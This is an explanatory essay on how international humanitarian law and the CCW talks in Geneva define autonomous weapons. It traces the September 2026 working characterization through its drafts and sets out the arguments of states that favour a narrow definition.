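# What counts as an AI weapon in arms control, and what the definitions leave out

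## What a weapons definition does in law

An autonomous weapon system, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. Navies have used weapons broadly like this for decades. The Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that shoots down incoming missiles, entered US service in 1980 and can search, track and fire without an operator's input. The international lawyer Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, points out that such guns have so far fired mostly at missiles and aircraft in places with few civilians, and that machine learning is starting to extend autonomous targeting to more kinds of targets and places.

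Governments have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014. Much of the argument has been about how to define them, and so which machines any new rules would cover. In September 2026 an expert group there agreed on a working definition. Most proposed definitions depend on what the human does rather than on the software, so a system can qualify without any AI. Blanchard and Bruun (2025) note in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* that some people count landmines. Much military AI does not qualify, because it sorts intelligence or suggests targets and never fires anything.

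### The law and the forum

International humanitarian law (IHL), also called the law of armed conflict, governs how the parties to a war may fight. According to The Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law, it prohibits some weapons outright and limits how anyone may use the rest. The main limits are distinction (attack only military objectives), proportionality (no attack whose expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the military advantage) and precautions (do what is feasible to check the target and spare civilians). These limits apply to every weapon, including those no treaty mentions by name. A system outside the definition of an autonomous weapon is therefore still subject to IHL, but not to any extra rules written for autonomous weapons.

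The Geneva talks take place under the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which has 128 parties. *The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons*, from the UN disarmament office (UNODA), explains that the Convention contains only general provisions and that the prohibitions and restrictions are in protocols annexed to it. The five protocols so far cover fragments that X-rays cannot detect, mines and booby-traps, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers and explosive remnants of war. Parties that want rules on a new class of weapon can negotiate a sixth. Since 2017 a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), made up of state delegations, has worked on autonomous weapons.

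Both the Convention's parties and the GGE decide by consensus. Consensus is weaker than unanimity because it requires only that no state formally objects. Ebo and Prizeman (2026), in *Revisiting consensus in multilateral disarmament negotiations*, stress that a state can join a consensus while holding serious reservations about the text. The rule also lets one state block any decision. After the parties' 2022 meeting, the campaigner Acheson (2022), in *Procedural tyranny continues at the CCW*, complained that Russia alone had overridden the priorities of the vast majority. The rule's legal basis is weak. *Majorities, Not Consensus*, published by the Hamburg peace research institute IFSH, recounts that the rules of procedure require the parties to adopt new protocols in the same manner as the original Convention, which the 1980 conference happened to adopt without a vote. The UN's own lawyers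 advised in 1995 that this did not bind the parties to consensus and that they could choose another procedure. The parties have kept consensus anyway, and states that wanted bans on landmines and cluster munitions went outside the Convention to get them.

Every word of a definition must therefore be one that no delegation objects to strongly enough to block, so definitions are often ambiguous.

### Scope, prohibition, exclusion

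A weapons treaty does three separate things that are easy to confuse. It defines its scope (what it is about), prohibits or restricts certain actions involving the things in scope, and makes exclusions.

Suppose some states sign a treaty on armed drones with four articles:

1. This treaty applies to any uncrewed aircraft that fires a projectile.
2. No party may fly one within a kilometre of a hospital.
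3. Each party reports every year how many it owns.
4. This treaty does not apply to aircraft that fire only signal flares.

A weapon inside the treaty's scope is subject to duties, here a reporting duty, but is not necessarily banned. The owner of a rifle-armed drone that patrols empty desert must report it but may keep flying it. If the drone passes a hospital, the owner has broken the treaty. A flare drone is outside the scope, so it can hover over the same hospital without anyone having to report it. A navy whose Phalanx guns met some future definition of an autonomous weapon would have to report them, but could keep using them as long as it did nothing the treaty's other articles forbid.

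A definition can exclude things without a separate exclusion clause. The drafters could delete Article 4 and write "any projectile other than a signal flare" into Article 1, with no change in effect. The word "projectile" already excludes a drone that carries a laser, whether or not anyone intended that. Changing one article can also require changes to another. If the drafters widen Article 1 to all uncrewed aircraft, the hospital rule will ground drones delivering blood, and they will need either a new exclusion or a weaker rule.

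Incendiary weapons, such as napalm, show the difference between banning a weapon and restricting its use. Buchan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review*, observes that no treaty or customary rule bans them in general. In his reading, the prohibition on unnecessary suffering rules out using them against people but leaves an army free to use them on unoccupied structures or vehicles, subject to the Convention's protocol on incendiary weapons.

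### Ways of drawing the line

Article 1 of the invented treaty sorts drones by one feature. Real drafters have used several kinds of test.

One way to define a weapon is by its physical effect. The first CCW protocol covers weapons whose primary effect is to injure with fragments that X-rays do not show. A laboratory can test for effects, though the word "primary" lets a maker argue that the forbidden effect is a side effect. This kind of definition is nearly useless for autonomy, since a missile does the same damage whether a person or a program aimed it.

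Definitions based on a weapon's designed purpose are more common. The Convention's protocol on blinding lasers covers lasers designed to cause permanent blindness, and its rules on mines cover munitions designed to explode when someone steps on them or a vehicle comes close. A state can evade such a definition by declaring a different purpose, and the evidence against its claim is in design files it keeps secret.

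A capability test classifies a system by what it could do, whatever its owner plans. An owner therefore cannot avoid the definition by promising to leave a dangerous mode switched off. But software capabilities cannot be seen from outside the system, and an update can add or remove them overnight.

A test of function performed classifies a system by what it does on a given occasion. The standard difficult case is the US Patriot air-defence missile, which Blanchard and Bruun use as their example. In manual mode, the operator decides to engage a target that the system has detected and selected. In "auto-fire" mode, the system engages the target independently. An inspector would have to know which mode the crew was using at the moment of firing. A state could also get round the test by having an operator press a button every time without looking.

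Last, drafters can list the items, as the schedules of the 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention do for particular chemicals. A list is the easiest of these approaches to check but probably also the easiest to evade, because a manufacturer can make a variant that is not on it.

Most definitions of autonomous weapons mix capability with function, covering systems that can select and engage targets without human intervention. Judged by capability, a Patriot missile system is an autonomous weapon even while its crew operates it manually, but judged by function it becomes one when the crew switches to auto-fire. Blanchard and Bruun conclude that the categories may have to depend on the particular use.

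### Weapon, weapon system, means and method

None of the main IHL treaties defines "weapon" for general purposes, but national manuals do. Sari compares about a dozen and finds that they define it in nearly the same way, as something designed or intended to kill, injure, damage or destroy. Australia's 2024 guide adds devices that neutralise objects, and covers devices "whether tangible or intangible", which brings in software. Some states, including France and Germany, count a cyber operation that disables a network or deletes data as an attack. Buchan infers that, on this approach, the code itself can be a weapon.

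A weapon system is the weapon plus the components it needs to work, such as sensors, launchers, computers and communication links. The hard part is deciding where the system ends. The Netherlands and Switzerland have argued that a targeting sensor acquired for a missile system belongs in any legal review of that missile system. Buchan treats the whole of Israel's Iron Dome, from the detection of a rocket to its interception, as one weapon system because the chain is unbroken. By contrast, Sari places decision-support systems, such as software that gives an intelligence officer a list of possible targets, outside the category of weapons because at least one human decision comes between their output and any use of force.

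Equipment that is not itself a weapon may still be a *means* of warfare. Buchan uses the term for such equipment when it directly affects a force's offensive capability, and he includes software that helps people pick targets. A *method* of warfare is the general way in which a force uses its weapons or means, such as high-altitude bombing or drone swarm attacks.

### Article 36 reviews

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, obliges each party to determine whether using a new weapon, means or method of warfare would break international law "in some or all circumstances". The meaning of "weapon, means or method" therefore determines what a state's lawyers have to examine. The duty applies when a state studies, develops, acquires or adopts one. A state that buys a weapon must do its own review rather than rely on the seller's.

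The article sets no procedure, but Buchan reconstructs the steps:

1. The reviewers ask whether the item is a weapon, means or method, and whether it is new. A material change makes an old item new. Software that passively defends a network needs another review once engineers modify it to pursue attackers on their own networks, whereas a drone that has merely become lighter does not.
2. They ask whether a specific rule prohibits or restricts it. A treaty on autonomous weapons would enter here, and only for a state that had joined the treaty and only for systems within its scope.
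3. If no specific rule applies, they test the item's normal or expected use against general rules, such as the ban on unnecessary suffering.

Reviewers can approve an item with conditions. Buchan imagines a driverless vehicle, armed with a machine gun, that distinguishes soldiers from civilians reliably at low speed, on stable ground and in good weather, but much less reliably otherwise. The reviewer could approve it and give commanders a checklist for its use.

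A system that falls outside a narrow definition of autonomous weapons therefore still needs a review if it is a weapon, means or method of warfare. More than 170 states are parties to the Protocol, but Buchan cites a 2019 estimate that fewer than twenty countries were known to conduct reviews, and those that do mostly keep the results secret. The United States, which is not a party, reviews weapons and weapon systems as a matter of policy, but not means and methods more generally. A targeting program that counts only as a means would therefore get a review in a state that follows Buchan's reading but could go without one in the United States.

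### The targeting cycle

Whether a program is part of a weapon depends largely on where it is used in the process that leads to an attack. NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for Joint Targeting* (2021) describes that process as choosing and ranking targets and matching a response to each, to create the effects the commander wants. The response can be non-violent. NATO's targets include organisations and "virtual entities", and its effects include changes in how people think and behave, so militaries "target" many things without using a weapon in the sense above.

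Deliberate targeting deals with targets that planners know about in advance. The US Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting* describes planners as typically working 72 to 96 hours ahead. Dynamic targeting deals with targets identified too late for that process, using a compressed version of the same checks.

1. Find. Analysts search sensor data and intelligence for people or objects of interest. This is where AI fits most naturally, because the volume of data is so large. The US programme Project Maven, for instance, runs image-recognition software over drone video and satellite pictures.
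2. Fix. Staff work out what the thing is and exactly where. Israel's "Where's Daddy?" system reportedly uses mobile phone data to alert operators when a person they have already marked arrives at a particular place.
3. Track. Operators keep the target under observation as it moves. Lattice, a product of the US company Anduril, fuses data from many sensors to do this.
4. Select. Staff develop a file on each candidate, compare candidates and rank them. Software can match a candidate to a target profile (a stored description of what a target looks like to the sensors) or suggest targets outright, as Israel's Habsora reportedly does by cross-referencing phone, image and location data.
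5. Approve. Reviewers check that the target is a lawful military objective and that the rules of engagement allow the attack. Approved targets go on a prioritised list. AI helps at the edges here, for instance by checking whether independent sources agree. The decision formally remains with people, although Sari warns that automation can reduce an operator's part to confirming what the machine has already produced.
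6. Engage. Operators make a final identification, to be sure that what is in front of them is the approved target, and then attack. Autonomous weapons do their work at this step.
7. Assess. Staff judge what the attack did and whether to repeat it. AI tools can help to estimate the damage from images.

An autonomous weapon carries out a small version of the earlier steps within the sixth. The Israeli Harpy, a munition that circles over an area until it finds a target, detects radar signals, compares them with a library of known hostile signatures and dives on a match without human approval. People choose the category of target, hostile radars of certain types, before launch, and the weapon finds the individual radar. Sari knows of no existing system that automates target selection from end to end, and doubts that a deployed weapon could do so at present, given the computing power and intelligence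 access it would need. Even with a Harpy, then, the people who programmed and launched it do part of the "selecting", and delegations in Geneva have disagreed for years about how much of the process that word covers.

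## The definition states agreed in Geneva in September 2026

The Group of Governmental Experts agreed on principles long before it agreed on a definition. In 2019 the Convention's parties endorsed eleven guiding principles. The first, which *Autonomous Weapon Systems and IHL* (International Committee of the Red Cross, 2025) still cites, is that IHL applies in full to autonomous weapons. Others hold that people, never machines, are responsible for what such weapons do, and that states must check whether new weapons are lawful. None of the eleven defines an autonomous weapon. The Group's report that year came closer by naming autonomy "in the identification, selection or engagement of a target" as an essential characteristic.

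In 2023 the parties gave the Group three years to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument". The elements were possible rules, and the parties left open whether the instrument would be a treaty. The Chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, worked from a single draft, the "rolling text", which he introduced in August 2024 and revised after each round of objections. The Group adopted its final report (CCW/GGE.1/2026/3) by consensus on 4 September 2026. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that the session ended in the early hours of 5 September. On the evening of 4 September the Chair had proposed to "stop the clock", a diplomatic device for keeping to a deadline.

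In plain words, paragraph 25 of the report describes a lethal autonomous weapon system (LAWS) as weapons and supporting technology that can together find, choose and attack a target in a way that kills, without anyone intervening while they do so. Sub-paragraphs A to C qualify this description. Delegations were careful to call it a "working characterization", meaning a description of the systems under discussion with no legal force of its own, although AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) described the text as "defining" these weapons.

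### The opening sentence

Sari's *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), a post on the European Journal of International Law's blog, EJIL: Talk!, quotes the adopted opening sentence, which starts from "a combination of one or more weapons and technological components operating together". The combination must include a weapon, so the definition excludes software that only recommends targets. The August 2024 draft also covered systems that "support" the autonomous tasks, but the November draft did not. Sensors, computers and data links count as components, and they need not be inside the weapon. If a radar on a truck finds targets for a drone that then attacks them, the truck and the drone can together be one autonomous weapon system.

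The combination must also be "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target". Engaging means attacking, and Sari finds that no participant proposed another meaning. The phrase "capable of" was more contentious. India had asked for "designed to" instead. China wanted to limit the text to systems "designed primarily to cause death to persons", because a device meant only to light up or mark a battlefield might kill someone by accident. The Chair answered with the example of the 88-millimetre anti-aircraft gun, which proved to be a formidable anti-tank weapon. Weapons are often used in ways their designers didn't intend, and intentions are hard to establish.

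On the afternoon of 4 September, a few hours before adoption, the Chair read several understandings into the record. The United Nations transcript of his words is unofficial and was made by speech-recognition software, which makes mistakes. In the transcript of the 31 August meeting, for example, "lethal force" several times appears as "little force" (United Nations, *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies*, 2026). Allowing for such errors, the Chair's position on capability is clear. He said that neither a system's designed purpose nor its main function decides whether the characterization covers it. He added that the Group had considered proposals to use each of these criteria and had not adopted them.

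The last condition is that the system can do all this "without intervention by a human being operating the system". Only operators count, so an engineer who wrote the targeting software two years earlier has not intervened. An operator who watches a Phalanx fire and could stop it but does not seems not to have intervened either. It is less clear whether an operator who approves every target without looking has intervened, because paragraph 25 sets no minimum for intervention. The Chair told delegations on 31 August that the characterization "is not about human control", which later paragraphs of the report deal with.

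### Identify, select, engage

The three verbs took two years to settle. The table follows the main drafts, as Sari and the UN's records give them.

| Draft | What the system does by itself | Other changes |
|---|---|---|
| 28 August 2024 | "identify, select and engage", or support those tasks | |
| 8 November 2024 | "identify and/or select, and engage" | No more "support"; an "integrated combination" of weapons and components |
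| 12 May 2025 | "select and engage" | "Lethal" means able to cause a person's death |
| 3 September 2025 | "select and engage" | No definition of "lethal" |
| 5 September 2025 | "identify, select and engage" | A new definition of identification |
| 18 December 2025 | "identify, select, and engage" | No definition of identification; "functionally integrated"; sub-paragraph A appears |
| 5 June 2026 | "identify, select, and engage" | Sub-paragraph A excludes systems when the attackers determine the target (first drafted in March) |
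| 31 August 2026 | "identify, select and engage" | "Operate together" replaces "functionally integrated"; "with lethal force" appears |
| 4 September 2026 | "identifying, selecting, and engaging" | "Operating together"; "loss of life" |

The Chair removed "identify" in May 2025 because he thought "select" already covered it, since a system normally has to identify something before it can select it. Some states replied that these are separate phases of targeting and that merging them could include weapons the Group had never meant to discuss. The ICRC then proposed restoring "identify", although its own definition had treated identification as part of selection since 2015. It also proposed defining the word to mean that a system scans its surroundings and matches what it finds to a stored target profile. By December the Chair had kept the word but deleted the definition.

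So the adopted text uses "identify" without an agreed meaning. Going through the Group's records, Sari found delegations and the Chair using it in at least five senses:

1. Detecting that something is there, as when a radar picks out an object from background noise.
2. Confirming that an object is the particular one the crew already meant to hit.
3. Matching an object to a target profile, for instance recognising a signal as that of a certain type of radar.
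4. Deciding, before anyone launches the weapon, which kinds of object it should look for.
5. Judging that an object is a military objective that the law allows an army to attack.

The meaning of "identify" matters because the adopted text joins the verbs with "and", so a system has to do all three things to qualify. If "identify" meant only detecting, it would exclude almost nothing, since any weapon with a working sensor does that. If it meant judging lawfulness, it could exclude nearly every existing weapon, since the Harpy and similar weapons compare signals and make no legal assessment. Deciding in advance what to look for is, by definition, a job for people. Sari calls profile-matching the dominant sense, and sub-paragraph A presupposes it, because people can write the profile without taking the system out of the characterization. Profile-matching is probably the safest reading, though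 a state that preferred another could cite the Group's own records.

The "and" joining identification and selection was a compromise. Under the November 2024 wording, "and/or", a system that identified and attacked targets would qualify even if a person selected them. Supporters of a plain "and" cited the Group's 2019 report, but Sari found that the report uses "or".

States that wanted the wider wording feared that an army could escape the characterization by giving a person one of the three tasks, however perfunctorily. Sari thinks the worry is sound but that "or" would not fix it. If a person makes every selection and the system only identifies and attacks, the person has chosen the targets in advance, which is the situation sub-paragraph A excludes. If a person does all the identifying and the system only selects and attacks, the system is applying preset rules to targets people have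 already found, and Sari thinks it would fall under the same exclusion. He would go back to "select and engage", with "select" covering the whole process from finding a target to settling on it. The important question would then be which parts of that process people do before activation and which they leave to the machine.

### What "lethal" requires

The Group's mandate covers *lethal* systems, but IHL protects people from injury as well as death, and it also protects civilian property. The May 2025 draft defined "lethal" as having the capacity to cause a person's death. The Chair deleted that definition as unnecessary in September 2025, but the Group argued about lethality again a year later, this time over whether to include it in the opening sentence.

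On 31 August 2026 the Chair proposed adding "with lethal force", which the United States, South Korea and others had requested. He said he needed the words to get consensus. Panama asked about a weapon that caused a civilian to lose a limb but not die. Russia would accept the phrase but preferred "with lethal consequences". The Chair resisted any wording that described a result, because nobody knows whether a weapon has killed until after it has fired.

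The adopted phrase, "in a way that results in loss of life", describes a result, but one of the Chair's understandings of 4 September is that the words "is capable of" govern everything after them, including the manner of engagement. On that reading, the system must be able to kill but need not kill on any particular occasion. Sub-paragraph B supports this reading in the December 2025 draft, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), which provides that a system stays within the characterization even if someone can use it only to injure people or damage objects on a given occasion. The Chair insisted that delegations read the opening sentence and sub-paragraph B together as one package.

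It is unclear whether the definition covers weapons that cannot kill, such as a drone that only fires nets at other drones. Senegal asked on 31 August whether autonomous systems without lethal force should fall outside it, and the Chair answered that sub-paragraph B brought them in if they injure people or damage objects. His understanding four days later covers systems "with the mentioned capability", which seems to leave them out. The question hardly arises for weapons with explosive warheads, such as the Harpy, which aims at radars but could presumably kill their crews.

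### Targets the attackers chose

People always do some of the targeting, as when they load a Harpy's library of radar signals. If that counted as human identification, no existing weapon would meet the definition. Sub-paragraph A, in its June 2026 wording, avoids this by not excluding a system merely because a person determined "a set of potential targets or characteristics thereof".

The sub-paragraph also excludes a system when "the personnel planning, deciding upon, or carrying out the attack" determine the specific target, or the specific group of targets, that it will engage. This excludes an ordinary guided missile. The American HARM missile homes in on radar emissions much as the Harpy does, but when its crew fires it at a radar they have already identified, they have chosen the target and the missile only steers, whereas a Harpy searches an area for any radar that fits. Sari notes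 that the difference can depend on launch settings, since a homing missile that its crew allows to attack any member of a class within a search area starts to resemble a Harpy.

The hardest words were "group of targets". The Chair recorded an understanding that a specific group is one the attackers have themselves determined, "for example, a particular formation that the personnel identified". A category or class within which the system decides which objects to attack is not a specific group, so the system still falls within the characterization. Under this understanding, a commander who sends missiles against "the tanks in that column" has chosen a specific group, while one who sends them against "any tank in this valley" has chosen a class.

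Several delegations wanted the tighter phrase "group of specific targets", which would have required people to pick out each member. The Chair refused because the word "group" would then add nothing to "specific targets". A missile can therefore select which tank in the column to hit without human input and still fall outside the definition. The Chair set no upper limit on the size of a group, which may cause future disputes. A formation of twelve tanks is an easy case, but an attacker could also describe an entire armoured division as a formation that its staff had identified.

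Delegates also disagreed about timing. Brazil and Pakistan, among others, worried about a weapon that lies dormant for a long time after people have set its targets. On 31 August the Chair tried to address this by requiring the attackers to determine "the moment of engagement" as well. Singapore objected that nobody can specify the exact moment at which even an ordinary missile will strike. The United Kingdom suggested "circumstances of engagement" and the United States "the timing of the attack", and the Chair asked delegates to consider both. His understandings of 4 September explain who must determine a specific group, but leave open how long before an attack that decision may be made.

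The exclusion also complicates the capability test in the opening sentence, because it depends on what people do in a particular attack rather than on what the system can do. A Patriot battery meets that test even in manual mode. If the crew picks the aircraft to be shot down, the exclusion seems to apply to that engagement, so the same battery could count as an autonomous weapon for one shot and not for the next. If the crew only confirms a target that the computer has picked, it is unclear whether the crew has "determined" it.

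Sari reports that delegations widely regard landmines as outside the characterization, since a mine reacts to whoever steps on it and does not compare targets. The Convention's protocol on mines already covers them.

### Loosely connected sensors

On 31 August 2026, the wording changed from "functionally integrated" to "operate together", which looked like a stylistic edit. The Chair explained that delegations understood the old term differently, that it sounded different in different languages, and that the simpler words "ultimately" conveyed "the same meaning". Most delegations welcomed the change, but the United Arab Emirates thought the old wording was technically more precise and the new wording perhaps broader.

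On EJIL: Talk!, Sari argues that the new wording is broader. Under functional integration, he says, a component belonged to the weapon system only if the weapon needed it to work. A military weather station that supplies data to a missile battery was not part of the system, because the data helps but the battery can fire without it. A launcher was part of the system, because a missile cannot fire without one.

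"Operating together" has no such requirement. Modern forces increasingly connect many sensors, computers and weapons in one network. One sensor may spot a vehicle, a program elsewhere may analyse the data, and whichever weapon is best placed may attack. The next attack may use a different sensor and weapon. The equipment that makes up the autonomous weapon system would then change from attack to attack, and it might be impossible to list in advance.

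Sari thinks the phrase "capable of" makes this worse. Read literally, it could make a sensor part of an autonomous weapon system merely because the sensor could feed data into one. States might then have to conduct Article 36 reviews of equipment that is neither a weapon nor a means of warfare. He doubts it is clear whether the Group intended this outcome, though he does not call it a flaw.

The literal reading is open to challenge because "capable" in the adopted sentence describes the combination, not each part of it. A weather station cannot identify, select and engage anything, so the definition would cover it only as part of a combination that can, and only if it operates together with the other parts. This resolves the concern that every sensor in an army would count on its own, but Sari's earlier point still stands, because "operating together" gives no test for how close the connection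 has to be. A lawyer asked to review a drone that takes data from forty sensors would not know whether to review only the drone or the sensors as well.

The Chair's assurance that the meaning had not changed predates Sari's article and does not address networks of this kind. Some delegations had stated their own assumptions on the same day. Pakistan accepted the new words on the understanding that they cover components spread over separate units. Australia, while the old wording was still under discussion, said that the aim was not to cover decision-support systems that supply information to an autonomous weapon. Those two positions are compatible only if there is a way to tell when a program that supplies information becomes a component, and the adopted sentence does not provide one.

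### Room for changes, and two more years

Sub-paragraph C keeps the characterization provisional. The December 2025 draft made it "without prejudice to any future understanding" and allowed for "the possible exclusion of certain types of systems". Türkiye relied on sub-paragraph C on 4 September, when it said for the record that it regarded paragraph 25 as merely descriptive. Cameroon valued the clause as a way to keep up with technology, while a state worried about its air defences can use it to ask for an exemption later.

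The Chair's understandings are provisional too. He placed them on the record of a formal session, but they are not part of paragraph 25. If a future treaty repeats the paragraph's wording, lawyers could use the understandings as evidence of what the negotiators meant. Under the general law of treaties, such preparatory work is only a supplementary aid to interpretation.

The report asked the parties to use their Seventh Review Conference in November 2026 to consider and endorse the elements and to decide by consensus how the Group should continue. Governments disagreed sharply on the second request. According to a machine-made transcript of the September preparatory meeting, the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, Austria argued that another mandate merely to deliberate would settle nothing and called for negotiations on a protocol. Russia saw no convincing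 case for new restrictions and wanted the Group to remain a forum for discussion. Türkiye had already declared that the Group's work should not become the basis for a legally binding instrument. Human Rights Watch counted 76 states in favour of negotiations, 70 of them parties to the Convention. Those 70 are a majority of the 128 parties, but a single objection can block a decision.

The review conference gave the Group two more years to draft an instrument, with meetings resuming in 2027, but did not decide what legal form the instrument would take. Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* lists the options that earlier sessions discussed, including a binding instrument under the Convention, a non-binding one, a clarification of how existing law applies, and no further legal measures. Paragraph 25 could therefore become the first article of a sixth protocol or a paragraph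 in a political declaration. A government that would accept a loose definition in a declaration may dispute its wording in a treaty.

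## The case for a narrow definition

Several governments that joined the September consensus would have preferred rules that affect far fewer weapons, but they differ in approach. China and Russia want the rules to cover only a small class of weapons. The United States describes the class broadly enough to include the Phalanx, but wants the rules to add nothing to existing law. Türkiye accepted the Geneva text, then stated for the record that it thinks the text requires little.

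### Weapons already in service

The United States and Russia both hold that existing law is enough. The United States took this position in *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2017). Russia took it in *Considerations for the report of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2021), where it also opposed a binding instrument and any moratorium on development.

The United States explained its reasoning more fully to the UN Secretary-General in 2025. It argued that a weapon is lawful unless a rule prohibits it, so nobody can presume a restriction just because the technology is new. The rules on attacks apply whatever equipment an army uses. The United States had also stressed a year earlier that these rules bind people, not machines, so the weapon itself doesn't need to be able to make legal judgements. On this reasoning, anyone who wants a new rule should first find a case that the existing rules miss.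 The 2024 submission proposed that the Geneva group work in that order, clarifying how IHL applies before looking for gaps.

On its own, this is an argument against any new rules. Once some new rules look likely, it becomes an argument for a narrow definition, because a broad one would apply them to weapons that armed forces have used for decades. The US examples go back to the computers that calculated artillery firing tables and the fire-control computers on Second World War ships. The modern ones are the Aegis naval air-defence system, the Patriot, and homing munitions such as the Hellfire and Javelin missiles.

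Lock-on-after-launch missiles, which leave the launcher before their own seekers have found the target, are the hardest of these to classify. A helicopter crew might know from another sensor that a tank is behind a ridge and fire over the ridge, leaving the missile to find the tank on the way down. That could be enough to meet a loosely worded definition. The argument for excluding the missile is that a person had already chosen that tank. Under US policy, a weapon is semi-autonomous if its users intend it to hit only targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected.

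The United States also tabled a paper in Geneva in September 2025, *The Autonomy Aspect of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, which appears in Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts*. Sari cites the paper for analysing these systems as weapons that apply force. That approach leaves out software that only informs a person who applies force.

The Convention already has a protocol on mines, and most states have also joined the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines. If a new instrument covered them too, the same mine would fall under several sets of rules, each binding a different group of states.

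The appeal to precedent has a weakness. If a homing missile is not an autonomous weapon, because a person chose its target, its good record is poor evidence about weapons that select their own targets. If it is an autonomous weapon, there is no obvious principle for excluding it. The US list mixes the two types. It includes the SMArt 155, an artillery shell that releases two submunitions, each of which scans the ground for an armoured vehicle as it falls. The shell resembles a guided missile when gunners fire it at vehicles they have identified, and a Harpy when they fire it into an area where tanks might be. The Phalanx and the Patriot in auto-fire mode are better precedents because they select individual targets, but they have mostly done so against missiles and aircraft.

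### Precision and civilian harm

The United States also argues that restrictions on autonomous weapons could cost civilian lives, because armies would keep using "dumb" weapons instead of "smart" ones. An army that can guide each shell needs fewer shells and smaller warheads. Software that recognises parts of a target could direct the strike at one of them and spare the surroundings. Commanders with better sensors can wait and gather more information before they fire. Designers can also make a munition disarm itself if it finds no target. Russia made a similar case to the Secretary-General in 2024, adding that machines avoid errors caused by an operator's mental state or "moral, religious, and ethical attitudes".

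The boldest version of this argument is in the *Draft articles on autonomous weapon systems* (2023), which Australia, Canada, Japan, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States submitted in Geneva. Under Article 5, commanders may need to consider using an autonomous weapon when that would be a feasible way to reduce civilian harm, so the duty to take precautions could sometimes be a reason to use one.

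These papers describe what autonomous weapons could do but offer no measurements. They also tend to treat hitting a target and choosing the right target as one ability. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot interceptors accurately hit a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three aircrew, after the system had wrongly classified both aircraft as incoming missiles. Russia lists soldiers' ethical attitudes among human failings, though those attitudes sometimes stop an unlawful attack.

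Even if the precision argument is right, it mainly counts against broad prohibitions, since a treaty can define a weapon without banning it. It counts against a broad definition only if the label itself does harm. The United States seems to fear this, since it urged governments not to "stigmatize new technologies". The fear is reasonable, because some engineers and investors would probably avoid anything a treaty called a lethal autonomous weapon, even if the treaty allowed it.

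### Vague terms and lawful research

The United States warned in its 2025 submission that "vague new standards", such as "meaningful human control", would hamper legitimate research and could outlaw decades-old practices. Russia (2018) doubted that anyone could develop criteria for how "significant" human control has to be.

The United States has a good illustration of the problem with requiring "control". An operator who reflexively presses a button to approve each strike the computer recommends has full control of the weapon but uses almost no judgement. A US Air Force system takes control from the pilot when a crash into the ground is imminent and returns it a few seconds later, once the danger has passed. This gives the pilot the outcome they wanted. A rule that required "control" might allow the first arrangement and forbid something like the second. The Singapore research school RSIS,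 which observed the September 2025 session, reported that some delegations objected to "context-appropriate human judgement and control" as ambiguous. Its supporters conceded that the phrase was not an established principle of IHL, but thought the Group should be willing to develop the law.

Türkiye, a large exporter of armed drones, addressed the report's effect on industry on 4 September 2026. According to the machine-made United Nations transcript, its delegate said that nothing in the report should affect lawful research, development or industrial activity, or require anyone to share source code or training data. The delegate read the report's references to human judgement and control as creating no new legal standard and not requiring constant direct control in every phase of a weapon's use. Autonomous functions, including those for navigation and self-protection, would remain permissible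 within limits that a person had already authorised. Türkiye also took each "must" in the report to restate a state's existing duties. It is not a party to Additional Protocol I, so on its reading the paragraph on legal reviews gives it no new duty.

The complaint about vagueness is fair, because a company can design to a strict limit more easily than to an unclear one. But IHL already depends on words like "excessive" and "feasible", and armies train people to apply them. US military policy requires "appropriate levels of human judgment", and the United States defends the word "appropriate" because it is flexible. A narrow definition can also be vague, so the remedy for vagueness is better drafting. Paragraph 25 covers only combinations that include a weapon, so it already excludes civilian robots such as those used in warehouses.

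### China's five conditions

China is the only one of these four governments to have proposed a new ban. Its list of conditions comes from an April 2018 paper that, according to Kania (2018) in *China's Strategic Ambiguity and Shifting Approach to Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, characterised autonomous weapons very narrowly. A few days after issuing the paper, the Chinese delegation announced that it wanted a protocol banning only the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons.

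In the 2018 paper, the conditions defined lethal autonomous weapons as a whole. In China's *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022) they define only an "unacceptable" part of the class:

1. Lethality: the system carries enough of a lethal payload.
2. Autonomy: no person intervenes or exercises control at any point in the task.
3. Impossibility of termination: nobody can stop it once it has started.
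4. Indiscriminate killing: it kills and maims regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets.
5. Evolution: it learns from its surroundings and expands its abilities beyond what people expected.

China suggested that states consider prohibiting systems with all five of the characteristics it listed, on the model of the protocol on blinding lasers. Under its proposal, "acceptable" systems could be highly autonomous, but people must always control them and be able to suspend them at any time. Each country would choose its own measures for these systems.

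It is hard to think of a weapon that meets all five conditions. An old anti-personnel mine comes closest, since it is lethal, needs no operator, cannot be switched off and explodes whoever steps on it, but it doesn't learn. A Harpy looks only for certain radars, so it fails the fourth condition as well as the fifth. Future weapons are also unlikely to meet all five, because few armies would want a weapon that attacks anything, cannot be stopped and changes in ways its owner did not foresee. Kania thought the Chinese military, which prizes centralised control, was unlikely to field "killer robots" of this kind.

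The fourth condition also makes the other four legally redundant, because IHL already prohibits weapons that are indiscriminate by nature, regardless of whether they learn or can be switched off. Also requiring the other conditions limits the ban to a small part of what is already illegal. A manufacturer could take a weapon out of the proposed ban by adding an off switch, but the weapon would still be unlawful.

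Some weapons also fall into neither category. A munition that circles without a radio link and attacks only tanks, which it recognises reliably, is not unacceptable, because it discriminates and doesn't evolve. It isn't acceptable either, because nobody can suspend it. But China described the list as open to additions and called for more specific criteria for autonomy and evolution, so it may not regard the scheme as finished.

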